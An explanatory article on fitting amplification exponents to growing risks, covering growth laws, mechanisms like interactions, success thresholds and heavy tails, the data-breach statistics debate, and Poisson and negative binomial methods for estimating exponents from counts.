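# Power-law and exponential models of growing risk, and how to fit an amplification exponent to data

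## Growth laws, exponents and the parts of a risk model

An amplification exponent measures how strongly growth in one quantity magnifies another quantity or itself. The term covers two different numbers. The risk exponent, α, describes how the harm a system produces depends on its size or power. If α = 1, a system twice as large produces twice the harm, and if α = 2, it produces four times the harm. The feedback exponent, p, describes how fast a quantity grows depending on its current size. Research on cities, epidemics, economic growth and artificial intelligence (AI) uses such exponents under various names and letters, and the two are easy to confuse because a high value of either produces a steep curve.

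A high α and a p above 1 lead to very different forecasts. A risk with a high α may double every few months, but its doubling time stays constant. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Capability, oversight and risk

Capability (C) is the measured size or power of the system that produces the risk, such as a city's population, an AI system's score on a benchmark or the length of the tasks it can complete. Oversight (O) is the measured amount of effort that reduces the risk, such as inspectors, audits, policing or safety staff. Risk (R) is the expected number of harmful events, or the expected loss, per unit of time. "Expected" means averaged over chance, so a factory with an expected three accidents a year may have one in some years and six in others.

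The simplest model that joins them is

R = A C^α / O^γ

where A is a constant that sets the units. A one per cent rise in capability raises risk by about α per cent. A one per cent rise in oversight lowers it by about γ per cent, and γ is therefore the oversight exponent. Logarithms turn the formula into a sum, log R = log A + α log C − γ log O, which is why most methods of estimating α begin by taking logs.

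Risk is superlinear in capability when α is above 1 and sublinear when α is below 1. The standard examples come from cities, with population in place of C. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, compares the economic output of US cities with a curve whose exponent is 1.12. Economic output is not a harm, but the same arithmetic applies. On that curve, a city with twice the population has about 2.17 times the output, or 9 per cent more per person. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) gives the general rule that the amount per person varies as population to the power of the exponent minus 1, so it is independent of city size only when the exponent is exactly 1. *The non-linear health consequences of living in larger cities* (2015) applies the same formula to counts of heart-attack deaths and abortions, and adds that exponents equally far above and below 1 do not have equal effects.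 Doubling the population raises a count by 130 per cent at an exponent of 1.2 and by 74 per cent at 0.8, compared with 100 per cent in the linear case.

Economists who model catastrophes also use this form. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) works with a hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, which nearly equals the expected count for rare events. He makes it proportional to total consumption raised to one power, divided by the total output of safety goods raised to another. His illustrative exponents are 0.4 for consumption and 0.3 for safety. These are guesses, because he looked for good data on safety spending and found none. In a later paper of the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) keep constant exponents but replace safety output with a policy choice, the share of feasible consumption that a society allows itself. A higher share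 means more risk. Both versions describe a whole society with two numbers and hold the exponents fixed however far the system grows, which is a strong assumption.

The value of α also depends on how capability is measured, so an exponent quoted without its measure means very little. If capability is measured by C² instead of C, α halves. Using the logarithm of C removes the power law altogether, and some respectable measures are logarithms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs improved exponentially. A risk proportional to some power of strength would be exponential in Elo, so it would have no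 α on the Elo scale.

### Four growth laws

One equation generates all the growth laws that the subject needs:

dX/dt = kX^p

Here dX/dt is the rate at which X grows, k is a positive constant and p is the feedback exponent. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, solve the equation for every value of p. The solutions fall into four kinds, leaving aside negative p, for which growth is slower than linear.

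| Law | p | X as a function of time t | Each doubling takes | Straight line on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | X₀ + kt | twice as long as the last | plain axes |
| Power law in time | between 0 and 1 | in the long run proportional to t^(1/(1−p)) | longer than the last, but less than twice as long | log-log axes |
| Exponential | 1 | X₀e^(kt) | the same time as the last | semi-logarithmic axes |
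| Hyperbolic | above 1 | proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/(p−1)) | less time than the last | log-log axes, with t_c − t in place of t |

The column on doubling is based on the time X needs to double, which is proportional to X^(1−p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. That factor is 2 at p = 0, 1 at p = 1 and a half at p = 2. For exponential growth, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. World population was growing at about 1.0 per cent a year in 2010, which *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) converts into a doubling time of 69 years.

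Values of p between 0 and 1 are common in epidemiology. According to *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial on fitting epidemic curves, the number of Ebola cases should grow more slowly than exponentially because the disease spreads through close contact and each patient can reach only a limited group of people.

When the exponent is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The time at which the equation reaches infinity is called the critical time, t_c, and the model must fail by then.

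The last column of the table describes how each law looks when plotted. On plain axes, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Semi-logarithmic axes make only the vertical axis logarithmic, so equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples. Log-log axes make both axes logarithmic. Plain axes are nearly useless for telling the laws apart, because everything faster than linear bends upward on them. On semi-logarithmic axes, exponential growth is a straight line, slower growth bends downward, and hyperbolic growth bends upward. On log-log axes, a power of time is a straight line whose slope is the power, while exponential and hyperbolic curves both bend upward.

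Hüsler and Sornette warn against confusing a power of t, which exists for all time, with a power of t_c − t, which ends at t_c; many authors call both power laws. The shape of a log-log plot against time also depends on the date chosen as zero, so a line that is straight with years counted from 1950 will bend with years counted from 1900. The shape of a semi-logarithmic plot does not depend on that date, but a constant background level added to an exponential makes the line curve upward, as hyperbolic growth would.

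Epidemiologists write the exponent as p. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* calls it the "deceleration of growth" parameter and restricts it to values from 0 to 1. Ord writes r for the same exponent, Grosjean and Huillet write γ, and Hüsler and Sornette write 1 + δ. Ord also describes a growth law outside the power-law family. If dX/dt equals X log X, then X grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore has to be hyperbolic only if dX/dt is assumed to be a power of X.

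### Superlinear in capability, exponential in time

The following five years of data are invented and serve as a worked example for trying out methods.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Incidents | 3 | 9 | 24 | 70 | 200 |
| Incidents per unit of capability | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 8.75 | 12.5 |
| Incidents as a multiple of the year before | – | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

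Incidents per unit of capability rise fourfold, so the risk is clearly superlinear in capability, with an α somewhere near 1.5. Over time, incidents grow exponentially. They multiply by nearly the same factor every year, and the bottom row shows no tendency to rise. This growth looks explosive on a plain plot, and the fifth year alone has more incidents than the other four together.

If capability grows exponentially and oversight stays constant, risk also grows exponentially for any α. With capability C = C₀e^(gt), risk R is proportional to C₀^α e^(αgt), which grows at rate αg. If capability doubles every year, an α of 1.5 multiplies the risk by 2.8 a year and an α of 10 multiplies it by 1,024. The second case is catastrophic, but it is still a straight line on semi-logarithmic axes, with a constant doubling time.

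A line of algebra gives the general relation between α and p. Suppose capability obeys the growth equation with feedback exponent p. Substituting R for C^α shows that risk then obeys an equation of the same form, with the feedback exponent

1 + (p − 1)/α

At p = 1 the second term vanishes, and α doesn't affect the kind of growth. At p above 1 the result is above 1 for every positive α, and risk reaches infinity on the same date as capability. At p below 1 the result is below 1, and even a superlinear risk grows more slowly than exponentially. For example, if capability rises linearly from zero and α is 3, risk rises as the cube of time. So α can change the rate of exponential growth, but faster-than-exponential growth requires feedback with p above 1, or a change in oversight or in the exponents themselves.

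Risk still follows an exponential if oversight grows exponentially. When oversight grows at rate h, risk grows at the rate αg − γh, which may be positive, zero or negative. Aschenbrenner derives a special case in which a society devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at that rate multiplied by the difference between the two exponents. With his values of 0.4 and 0.3 and total growth of 2 per cent a year, the hazard would rise by 0.2 per cent a year and take about 350 years to double. In his model the hazard has no upper limit, but it does not become infinite at a finite critical time.

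### The tail exponent

"Power law" also refers to a pattern in the sizes of things. In 1913 the physicist Felix Auerbach ranked German cities by population and found that the city of rank r had about 1/r of the population of the largest. Altmann checks the rule on Dresden, then the sixth-largest city, whose population was 1/6.22 of Berlin's. Under this rule, the number of cities larger than a given size falls as a power of that size. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, name earthquakes and power outages as further candidates, and note that the pattern usually holds only in the tail, above some minimum size.

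A tail exponent describes how quickly large values of one variable become rare, while the risk exponent relates two variables. Cities show both patterns. Auerbach's rule describes how many cities there are of each size, the exponent of 1.12 relates a city's size to what it produces, and neither follows from the other. The notation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of exponent, because *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, like much of the literature on size distributions, uses α for the tail exponent.

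A single risk can have both a growth exponent and a tail exponent. The number of incidents a year might grow as C^α while the damage per incident follows a power-law distribution. Then α governs how often incidents happen, and the tail exponent governs how much of the damage comes from the few largest. If the probability of a loss of size x falls off as 1/x² or more slowly, with no upper limit, the average loss is infinite. Expected loss per year is then useless as a definition of R, so R has to be defined as a count of events instead.

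### Some statistical vocabulary

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. If incidents occur independently, a model with an expected count of three for the first year gives a probability of 22 per cent to the three incidents in the invented data, and a model with an expected count of six gives 9 per cent. Multiplying such probabilities over all five years gives the likelihood of the whole series, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is the value that makes this likelihood largest. The common alternative is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Clauset and his colleagues estimate tail exponents by maximum likelihood because least squares can be substantially wrong for such data.

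A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the same random process produced new data. Under the usual assumptions, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true value about 95% of the time.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the invented data, the logarithm of capability has a correlation of exactly 1 with the year because capability doubles every year. The logarithm of any other quantity that grew by a constant percentage each year over those five years would also have a correlation of 1 with the year.

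Out-of-sample testing means fitting a model to one part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest, for instance fitting years one to four and predicting the 200 incidents of year five. It guards against models with so many adjustable parameters that they could have matched any past data.

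## Why risk can grow faster than the system that produces it

If a factory adds identical machines that fail independently, twice as many machines have twice as many accidents, and the exponent α is 1. An exponent above 1 requires a mechanism that makes each unit more dangerous as the system grows. The main candidates are interactions between parts, success thresholds and heavy-tailed losses. It is easy to derive an exponent above 1 from each of these, but the derivations rest on assumptions that real systems often break.

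### Interactions between parts

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If every pair has the same small chance of a harmful interaction, going from ten parts to twenty multiplies the expected harm by about 4.2, which makes the exponent α slightly higher than 2. If harm requires three parts to interact, α is near 3.

Parts also fail on their own, and the number of those failures grows in proportion to n, the number of parts. So the expected number of accidents is an + bn(n − 1)/2, where a is the accident rate of one part and b is the rate for one pair. The local exponent, meaning the value of α at a given size, rises from near 1 toward 2 as the system grows. An α of 1.4 measured on small systems would be too low for large ones.

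The best-known argument of this kind is in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators do not expect and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow did not propose an exponent. Counting pairs is at most a crude version of his idea of complexity, and it leaves out coupling.

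Researchers on "high-reliability organizations", including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow by pointing to systems such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight operations, which they considered complex and tightly coupled but which had few serious accidents. Scott Sagan's study of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reached conclusions closer to Perrow's. The dispute is hard to settle with accident records, because a system with a small yearly chance of disaster can go a few decades without one.

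A simpler problem with the pair count is that most pairs never interact. If each part interacts with only four others, whatever the system's size, 10 parts have 20 interacting pairs and 20 parts have 40, so α is back to 1. If the number of partners per part grows as n^b, α is 1 + b.

Designers can keep the exponent low by dividing a system into modules. Suppose each module has five parts, all ten pairs inside it interact, and any two modules share a single connection. Ten parts then have 21 interactions and twenty have 46, which gives an exponent of about 1.1. This protection weakens as the system grows, because the number of connections between modules increases in the same way as the number of pairs of parts. With 1,000 parts, there are 2,000 interactions inside modules and 19,900 between them. The total is still far below the 499,500 possible pairs, but the local exponent has risen to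 1.9.

### Success thresholds

Some harms occur only when an attempt succeeds, and success may require a certain level of capability. A common curve for the probability of success is

P = C^k / (C^k + θ^k)

where θ is the capability at which half of all attempts succeed and k sets how sharply success rises around that point. Dividing P by 1 − P gives (C/θ)^k, so the odds of success follow an exact power law with exponent k. The probability can't follow one, because it can't exceed 1. Differentiating log P with respect to log C gives its local exponent:

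k(1 − P)

For k = 3, the exponent is 2.7 when the probability is 0.1 and 0.3 when it is 0.9. The table below shows what happens as capability doubles.

| Capability as a multiple of θ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Multiple of the previous value | – | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Local exponent | 2.95 | 2.67 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

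If the number of attempts is fixed, the risk has these same exponents, so no constant α fits it. A researcher with data from only the left side of the table would find a steady exponent near 3, and extrapolating it would soon predict more successes than attempts. Someone who compared only the points where P is 0.1 and 0.9 would get an exponent of 1.5, which is correct only where half of the attempts succeed.

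A high k can arise when an attack has several steps. If there are three steps and the chance of completing each is proportional to C, doubling C makes success eight times as likely while the chances are small. The effect is weaker if the attacker can retry a failed step. It is also weaker if some targets are easy and others very hard, because the average success rate then rises gradually even though each target has a sharp threshold.

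The larger objection is that θ may change. The probability depends only on the ratio of capability C to θ, so it stays the same if defenders raise θ in proportion to C. A fit to the data would then give an α of 0 whatever the value of k.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Total losses can grow faster than the number of events even if the distribution of loss sizes stays the same. Let the probability that an event causes a loss above x be (u/x)^μ, where u is the smallest loss that counts and μ is the tail exponent. (The probability density then falls off with exponent μ + 1, which some authors quote instead.) The largest loss among N events is typically about the size that one event in N exceeds. Setting (u/x)^μ equal to 1/N gives x = uN^(1/μ).

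When the tail exponent μ is below 1, the few largest events make up most of the total loss, so the total grows roughly as N^(1/μ), where N is the number of events. If μ is 0.7, the exponent is 1.43, and twice as many events typically bring 2.7 times the loss, even without feedback. When μ is above 1, the average loss is finite and the total is proportional to N in the long run.

Yearly risk can stay constant even while cumulative losses grow faster than linearly with time. Suppose that a country has 100 events every year and μ is always 0.7. Every year has the same distribution of losses, so the risk per year is constant. But the country's cumulative losses since records began will typically grow as the 1.43 power of time, because a longer record has more chances of containing an enormous event. Yearly risk does grow superlinearly with the number of events per year. A country with 200 events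 a year and the same μ would have a typical annual loss 2.7 times as large. "Typical" here means something like the median, since the expected loss is infinite.

The derivation also assumes that losses have no upper limit. If the largest possible loss is M, the total becomes proportional to N after roughly (M/u)^μ events, when the largest loss so far comes close to M. If M is 10,000 times u and μ is 0.5, that takes only about 100 events.

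### The dispute over data breaches

Data breach sizes have some of the heaviest tails on record. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analyzed 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 personal records, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, which was stable over time and similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. The number of breaches rose faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then leveled off.

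From the tail exponent they derived that the cumulative number of stolen records grows at least as fast as the 1.4 power of time, and concluded that privacy "is necessarily becoming more and more insecure". This conclusion holds for the cumulative total, but how much it matters depends on how long stolen records stay useful, since people can change a password but not a date of birth.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no growth in the typical size or daily number of data breaches. Their list, from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian nonprofit, contained 4,571 breaches publicized in the United States between 2005 and September 2015, of which 2,253 had a record count. They separated negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, from malicious ones, and fitted models in which the typical size and the daily number could change as a polynomial in time.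 In every case, a constant scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The median breach size was 383 records for negligent breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones.

They also showed that a constant process can produce increases large enough to make alarming headlines. Figures from the security company Symantec implied 62 per cent more breaches in 2013 than in 2012 and, after a correction to one large case, 282 per cent more exposed records. In simulations without any trend, the number of breaches rose by that much in 14 per cent of year-to-year changes, and the number of exposed records did so in 18 per cent.

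This analysis is weakest for the largest breaches. Its models let the typical breach size change over time but held the spread of sizes fixed, so they could easily miss growth confined to the largest breaches. Edwards and his colleagues examined breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and again found no trend, but only 93 of those were malicious. A rough calculation for that many events gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the annual growth rate, and their criterion would have selected a model with a trend only if growth had been near 10 per cent a year.

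Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied only the tail, using 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to April 2015. They agreed that the frequency had barely changed, at about 76 a year worldwide, but found that the tail exponent had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37 and the estimated maximum breach size had risen to about 200 million records. Because they found a maximum, they attributed the upward bend in cumulative losses to the changing size distribution rather than to the N^(1/μ) effect that Maillart and Sornette had relied on earlier.

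Separating breaches by cause resolves part of the disagreement. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, used 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records from January 2005 to September 2017. The frequency of all large breaches was still flat, but hacks by outsiders were becoming more frequent. Their frequency grew by 8 per cent a year for hacks of more than 10,000 records, 11 per cent for those above 100,000 and 19 per cent for those above a million. Since the total stayed flat, other kinds of large breach must have become rarer. The malicious group in *Hype and heavy tails* combined 469 hacks with 312 cases of insider theft and card fraud, which would have diluted a trend of this size.

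Their attempt at an out-of-sample test is harder to interpret. For the last six months of 2018, they forecast a median of 0.5 billion hacked records, with a 5 per cent chance of more than about 7 billion. They report an outcome of about 4.5 billion and describe it as close to the median, but it would be near the 90th percentile of their forecast. A forecast with a range this wide is also difficult to refute with one result.

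The counts are also uncertain. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency in the United States*, point out that databases grow when states pass notification laws, when the media pay more attention and when the compilers add sources. Reporting delays make the counts for recent years too low. To avoid these problems, they used mandatory reports to the attorneys general of eight states from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how many breaches had not yet been reported. Breach frequency was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states.

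This is better evidence on frequency than the earlier databases offer, and it fits the flat counts that both sides had found up to 2015. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study 2025* (2025) also supports the later rise, reporting that significant security incidents increased by 650 per cent over 15 years, or about 14 per cent a year. However, that figure covers more than data breaches, and wider reporting could account for some of the increase.

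Heavy tails in breach size make total cost grow faster than the number of breaches only if cost rises steeply enough with size. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power β, the tail exponent of cost is μ/β, where μ is the tail exponent of breach size. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite estimates for β of 0.76 in breaches of up to 100,000 records and 0.3 in data that include larger ones. With a μ of 0.7, a β of 0.76 makes the total cost of N breaches grow as N^1.09. A β of 0.3 gives a tail exponent of 2.3, so the average cost is finite and total cost is proportional to N.

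### From trends in time to an exponent

These are all trends over time, so none of them is an estimate of α. The 2019 paper mentions a Microsoft estimate that the volume of data online would grow fiftyfold between 2016 and 2020. The paper's own model has the distribution of hacking losses, measured in records, growing about tenfold in roughly five years. On these numbers, losses grew more slowly than the data, which would put α below 1, but the periods differ and a projected data volume is a poor measure of exposure.

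Comparisons between firms measure α more directly. Wheatley and colleagues (2015) studied 4,950 companies listed on US exchanges, 400 of which had suffered a total of 735 breaches. The frequency of breaches grew as the 0.6 power of a company's market value, so a company worth twice as much had about 1.5 times as many. One explanation they consider is that attackers can reach a company only through its surface, and the surface of a solid grows as the two-thirds power of its volume. Another is that breaches strike a company's largest subunit, whose size also grows more slowly than the whole.

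The size that one breach in ten exceeds also grew, as the 0.66 power of market value up to about $10 billion, and then leveled off. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average size, so the exponents add. If average breach size grew at the same rate as this threshold, the number of records lost per year would grow as the 1.26 power of market value below $10 billion. Records lost would then grow faster than market value, even though breach frequency and size each grow more slowly than it. α would be 0.6 if R counts breaches and 1.26 if R counts records.

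Results differ when size is measured in other ways. Maillart and Sornette measured an organization's size by its number of people and found that the 99th percentile of losses grew as the 1.3 power of size. Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the enrollment of US universities and the size of their breaches. Both results could be true if size affects only the most extreme losses, but an estimate of the 99th percentile from 374 organizations depends on very few events.

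### Learning, redundancy and defense

Learning is one of several processes that lower the exponent. If each doubling of accumulated experience cuts the accident rate per unit of activity by 20 per cent, the rate is proportional to experience to the power −0.32. In a system that grows exponentially, accumulated experience grows in proportion to size, so learning subtracts 0.32 from α. An exponent of 1.2 would fall to 0.88.

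This assumes that the hazard doesn't adapt, but attackers learn too. Edwards and his colleagues suggest that improvements by attackers and defenders may have canceled out in their data. They call this a Red Queen effect, after the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with rivals.

Redundancy can have an even larger effect. If each of r independent safeguards fails with probability q, all of them fail with probability q^r. When q is 0.1, every additional safeguard cuts the risk tenfold. Designers who add one safeguard for each tenfold increase in the system's size therefore reduce α by 1.

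The calculation fails if the safeguards share a weakness. If a common fault disables all of them once in a thousand times, adding more safeguards can't reduce the risk below that level. In computing, safeguards can share a weakness by relying on the same software or vendor. Perrow also objected that redundant parts add new interactions. Maillart and Sornette recommend internal barriers because they infer that an attacker who has entered an organization can take many records about as easily as a few.

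Near misses can show which safeguards matter. When the 2011 tsunami struck Japan, the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant kept one external power line and avoided the complete blackout that occurred at Fukushima Daiichi. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) ask whether Daini was better or just lucky, and argue that breach databases should record near misses too. A database limited to costly incidents leaves out most of the evidence people could learn from.

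Investment in defense also lowers risk, but the net effect depends on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In each model, growing investment by the two sides favors the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. They suggest this pattern may help us understand uses of AI that scale up existing capabilities.

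Risk can rise and then fall as an attacker and a defender both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the two search independently, each finding any given flaw with probability a. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability a(1 − a). The expected number of usable flaws is 0.9 when a is 0.1, rises to 2.5 when a is 0.5, and falls back to 0.9 when a is 0.9.

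The model R = A C^α / O^γ can't reproduce this reversal with fixed exponents, because equal growth in capability C and oversight O always raises the risk if α > γ and always lowers it if α < γ.

The defender's advantage at high spending also depends on conditions the calculation leaves out. New versions of a program introduce new flaws, which can keep both sides at the stage where attackers gain. Finding a flaw helps only if users install the fix, and many delay. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite a study of browser traffic in which the time users took to replace outdated software followed a power law.

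Insurance data provide some evidence that defenses can improve faster than attacks. The insurer Allianz reports in *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) that the severity of its cyber claims fell by more than 50 per cent and the frequency of claims above €1 million by about 30 per cent, even as attacks became more numerous and sophisticated. Allianz attributes the decline to larger companies' spending on security. Changes in which companies buy insurance, or in what their policies cover, could also explain part of it.

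## Fitting the risk exponent to counts and to comparisons between units

Most estimates of α come from comparing units of different sizes, such as the companies whose data breaches grew as the 0.6 power of market value. The data for each unit are its capability and its number of incidents. The simplest methods leave out oversight, so they estimate α correctly only if oversight doesn't vary with size.

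### Least squares on logarithms

In logarithms, R = A C^α is a straight line with slope α. If x is the logarithm of a unit's capability, x̄ the average of x and y the unit's number of incidents, the least-squares slope is

α = Σ(x − x̄) log y / Σ(x − x̄)²

The invented data in the first section have 3, 9, 24, 70 and 200 incidents at capabilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. We treat these here as five separate units rather than five years, because trends over time bring other problems. With base-2 logarithms, x runs from 0 to 4. The numerator is 15.08 and the denominator is 10, so α is 1.51.

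The usual formula gives this slope a standard error of only 0.013, because it estimates the error from the points' scatter around the line, and the invented counts are much smoother than real ones. Where three incidents are expected, chance would often produce one or five. By a rough calculation, counts of independent random incidents would lie this close to a smooth curve about once in 700 tries. With realistic chance variation, the standard error of the least-squares slope would be about 0.18.

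This method assumes that the units are independent and that the scatter of log y around the line is normally distributed with the same spread at every size (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016, *Is this scaling nonlinear?*). If the data break these assumptions, an interval that excludes 1 doesn't show that α differs from 1.

A high R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is no reassurance. In *Multi-scale analysis of rural and urban areas*, Ghosh, Chattopadhay and Basu (2023) found values often above 0.8 or 0.9 for totals such as workers and schools in Indian districts, but totals produce such values almost automatically because larger districts have more of almost everything. Suppose α is 1.1, the logarithm of population has a standard deviation of 1, and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.3. R² is then 0.93 for the total and 0.10 for the amount per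 person, although both fits contain the same information about α.

### Zero counts and uneven variance

Zero has no logarithm, so researchers who use logs usually drop the units without incidents. This makes small units look more dangerous than they are. If small units average 0.5 incidents and incidents follow the Poisson distribution, 61 per cent of these units will have none, and the rest will average 1.27. Units with ten times the capability and an average of 5 incidents are almost never dropped. The true α between the two groups is 1, but the averages of the remaining units give an estimate of 0.6.

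Adding 1 to every count before taking logs keeps units with zero counts in the fit but flattens the slope. In the invented data, which contain no zeros, it lowers α from 1.51 to 1.41.

Taking logs can also bias α when every count is positive. The average of a set of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, and the gap widens as the numbers vary more relative to their mean. Suppose half of all small units have 2 incidents and half have 18, while units with ten times the capability are split evenly between 90 and 110. The averages are 10 and 100, so α is 1. Averaging the logs and converting back gives 6 and 99.5, which raises the slope to 1.22. The small units vary more relative to their mean, so averaging logs underestimates their risk by more.

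Economists had used logs to estimate trade between countries for decades before *The Log of Gravity* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2006) drew attention to this bias. Santos Silva and Tenreyro simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, with a true exponent of 1. When the variance equaled the mean, least squares on logs overestimated the exponent by 0.21 on average. They then rounded the data to whole numbers, which created many zeros. Dropping the zeros made the estimate 0.24 too low, and adding 1 to every value before taking logs made it 0.39 too low. Their preferred method, which uses the Poisson likelihood, was off by 0.02.

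Least squares on logs did better in one of their four cases, where the standard deviation was proportional to the mean, provided the data were not rounded. It had no bias and a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the Poisson method. In a later review, *The Log of Gravity at 15*, Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) accept that the bias from logs is small in many applications, but they see little reason to keep using logs, because the bias can also be large.

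### Poisson and negative binomial fits

The Poisson method works with the counts directly. Let λ = A C^α be the expected number of incidents in a unit. The logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = Σ(y log λ − λ − log y!)

and the estimates of A and α are the values that make it largest. At those values, two sums equal zero:

Σ(y − λ) = 0 and Σ(y − λ) log C = 0

The first condition makes the predicted total equal the actual total. The second does the same after multiplying each unit's incidents by the logarithm of its capability. Neither condition takes the logarithm of a count, so units with zero incidents cause no problem.

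For the invented data, A is 3.02 and α is again 1.51. The predicted counts are 3.0, 8.6, 24.5, 70.0 and 199.8. The standard error is

1 / √(Σλ(x − x*)²)

where x is now the natural logarithm of capability and x* is its average weighted by λ. This comes to 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.7. Unlike the least-squares error, it reflects the number of incidents, 306 in this case. With a tenth as many incidents in the same pattern, it would be about 0.31.

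A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Real incidents often come in clusters, as when one attacker strikes repeatedly, and the variance then exceeds the mean. If the variance is four times the mean in every unit, the standard error doubles to 0.20 and the interval widens to between 1.1 and 1.9. Five points are too few to estimate the ratio of variance to mean. Software that estimated it from these points would give a value far below 1 and cut the standard error to about 0.01.

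The estimate of α is less fragile. The Poisson method converges on the right exponent as long as the formula for the mean is correct, however the data are distributed, and Santos Silva and Tenreyro recommend it even for amounts of money. The standard errors then require a robust formula, which uses the actual scatter of the data and works only with far more than five units.

The negative binomial distribution builds the extra variation into the likelihood. It lets the expected count vary at random between units of the same capability, and an additional parameter, φ, sets how much. The variance is λ + φλ², and the log-likelihood is

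log L = Σ[log Γ(y + 1/φ) − log Γ(1/φ) − log y! + y log(φλ) − (y + 1/φ) log(1 + φλ)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As φ approaches 0, this turns into the Poisson formula. A φ of 0.1 means that expected counts typically differ by about 32 per cent between units of equal capability.

| Method applied to the invented data | α | Standard error |
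|---|---|---|
| Least squares on logs | 1.51 | 0.013 (not informative) |
| Poisson | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Poisson, variance four times the mean | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| Negative binomial, φ set to 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.20 |

The methods agree here because the points lie almost exactly on a power law. When the points don't follow a power law, the estimate of α depends on which units the method weights most. The Poisson fit gives the largest unit in the example 66 times the weight of the smallest. The negative binomial fit with φ at 0.1 gives the largest unit four times the weight of the smallest, and least squares on logs weights them equally. A large disagreement between the methods is therefore a sign that α changes with size.

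Negative binomial fits work for counts but not for monetary losses. As Santos Silva and Tenreyro point out, the results of such a fit depend on the unit of measurement, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars could change α.

### Error in the capability measure

All these methods treat capability as known exactly. Random error in it pulls α toward zero, because some units with a high measured value are really smaller units with a lucky measurement, and their incident counts are correspondingly low. If the error in log C is independent of the true value, least squares on logs gives on average

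true α × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log C and E is the variance of the error. The same factor applies to a Poisson fit if both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions.

In the invented data, V is 2 squared doublings. If the typical error in capability is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, then E is 0.25 and the fitted α shrinks from 1.51 to 1.34. If the typical error is a full doubling, the fitted α shrinks to 1.01, and a strongly superlinear risk looks linear.

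Adding more units does not remove this bias, because the standard error shrinks around the wrong value. A wider range of capabilities reduces the bias by raising V. With only the three smallest units, an error of half a doubling would reduce an α of 1.51 to 1.10.

Two independent measurements of each unit's capability make a correction possible. If they are equally noisy, the correlation between their logs estimates V / (V + E), and dividing the estimated exponent by this correlation corrects it. For example, if the correlation is 0.8, an estimate of 1.2 becomes 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5.

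Random error in the incident counts widens the interval around α but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the error is unrelated to size. Error that changes with size does bias it. For example, if large companies report a higher share of their breaches than small ones, the estimate will be too high.

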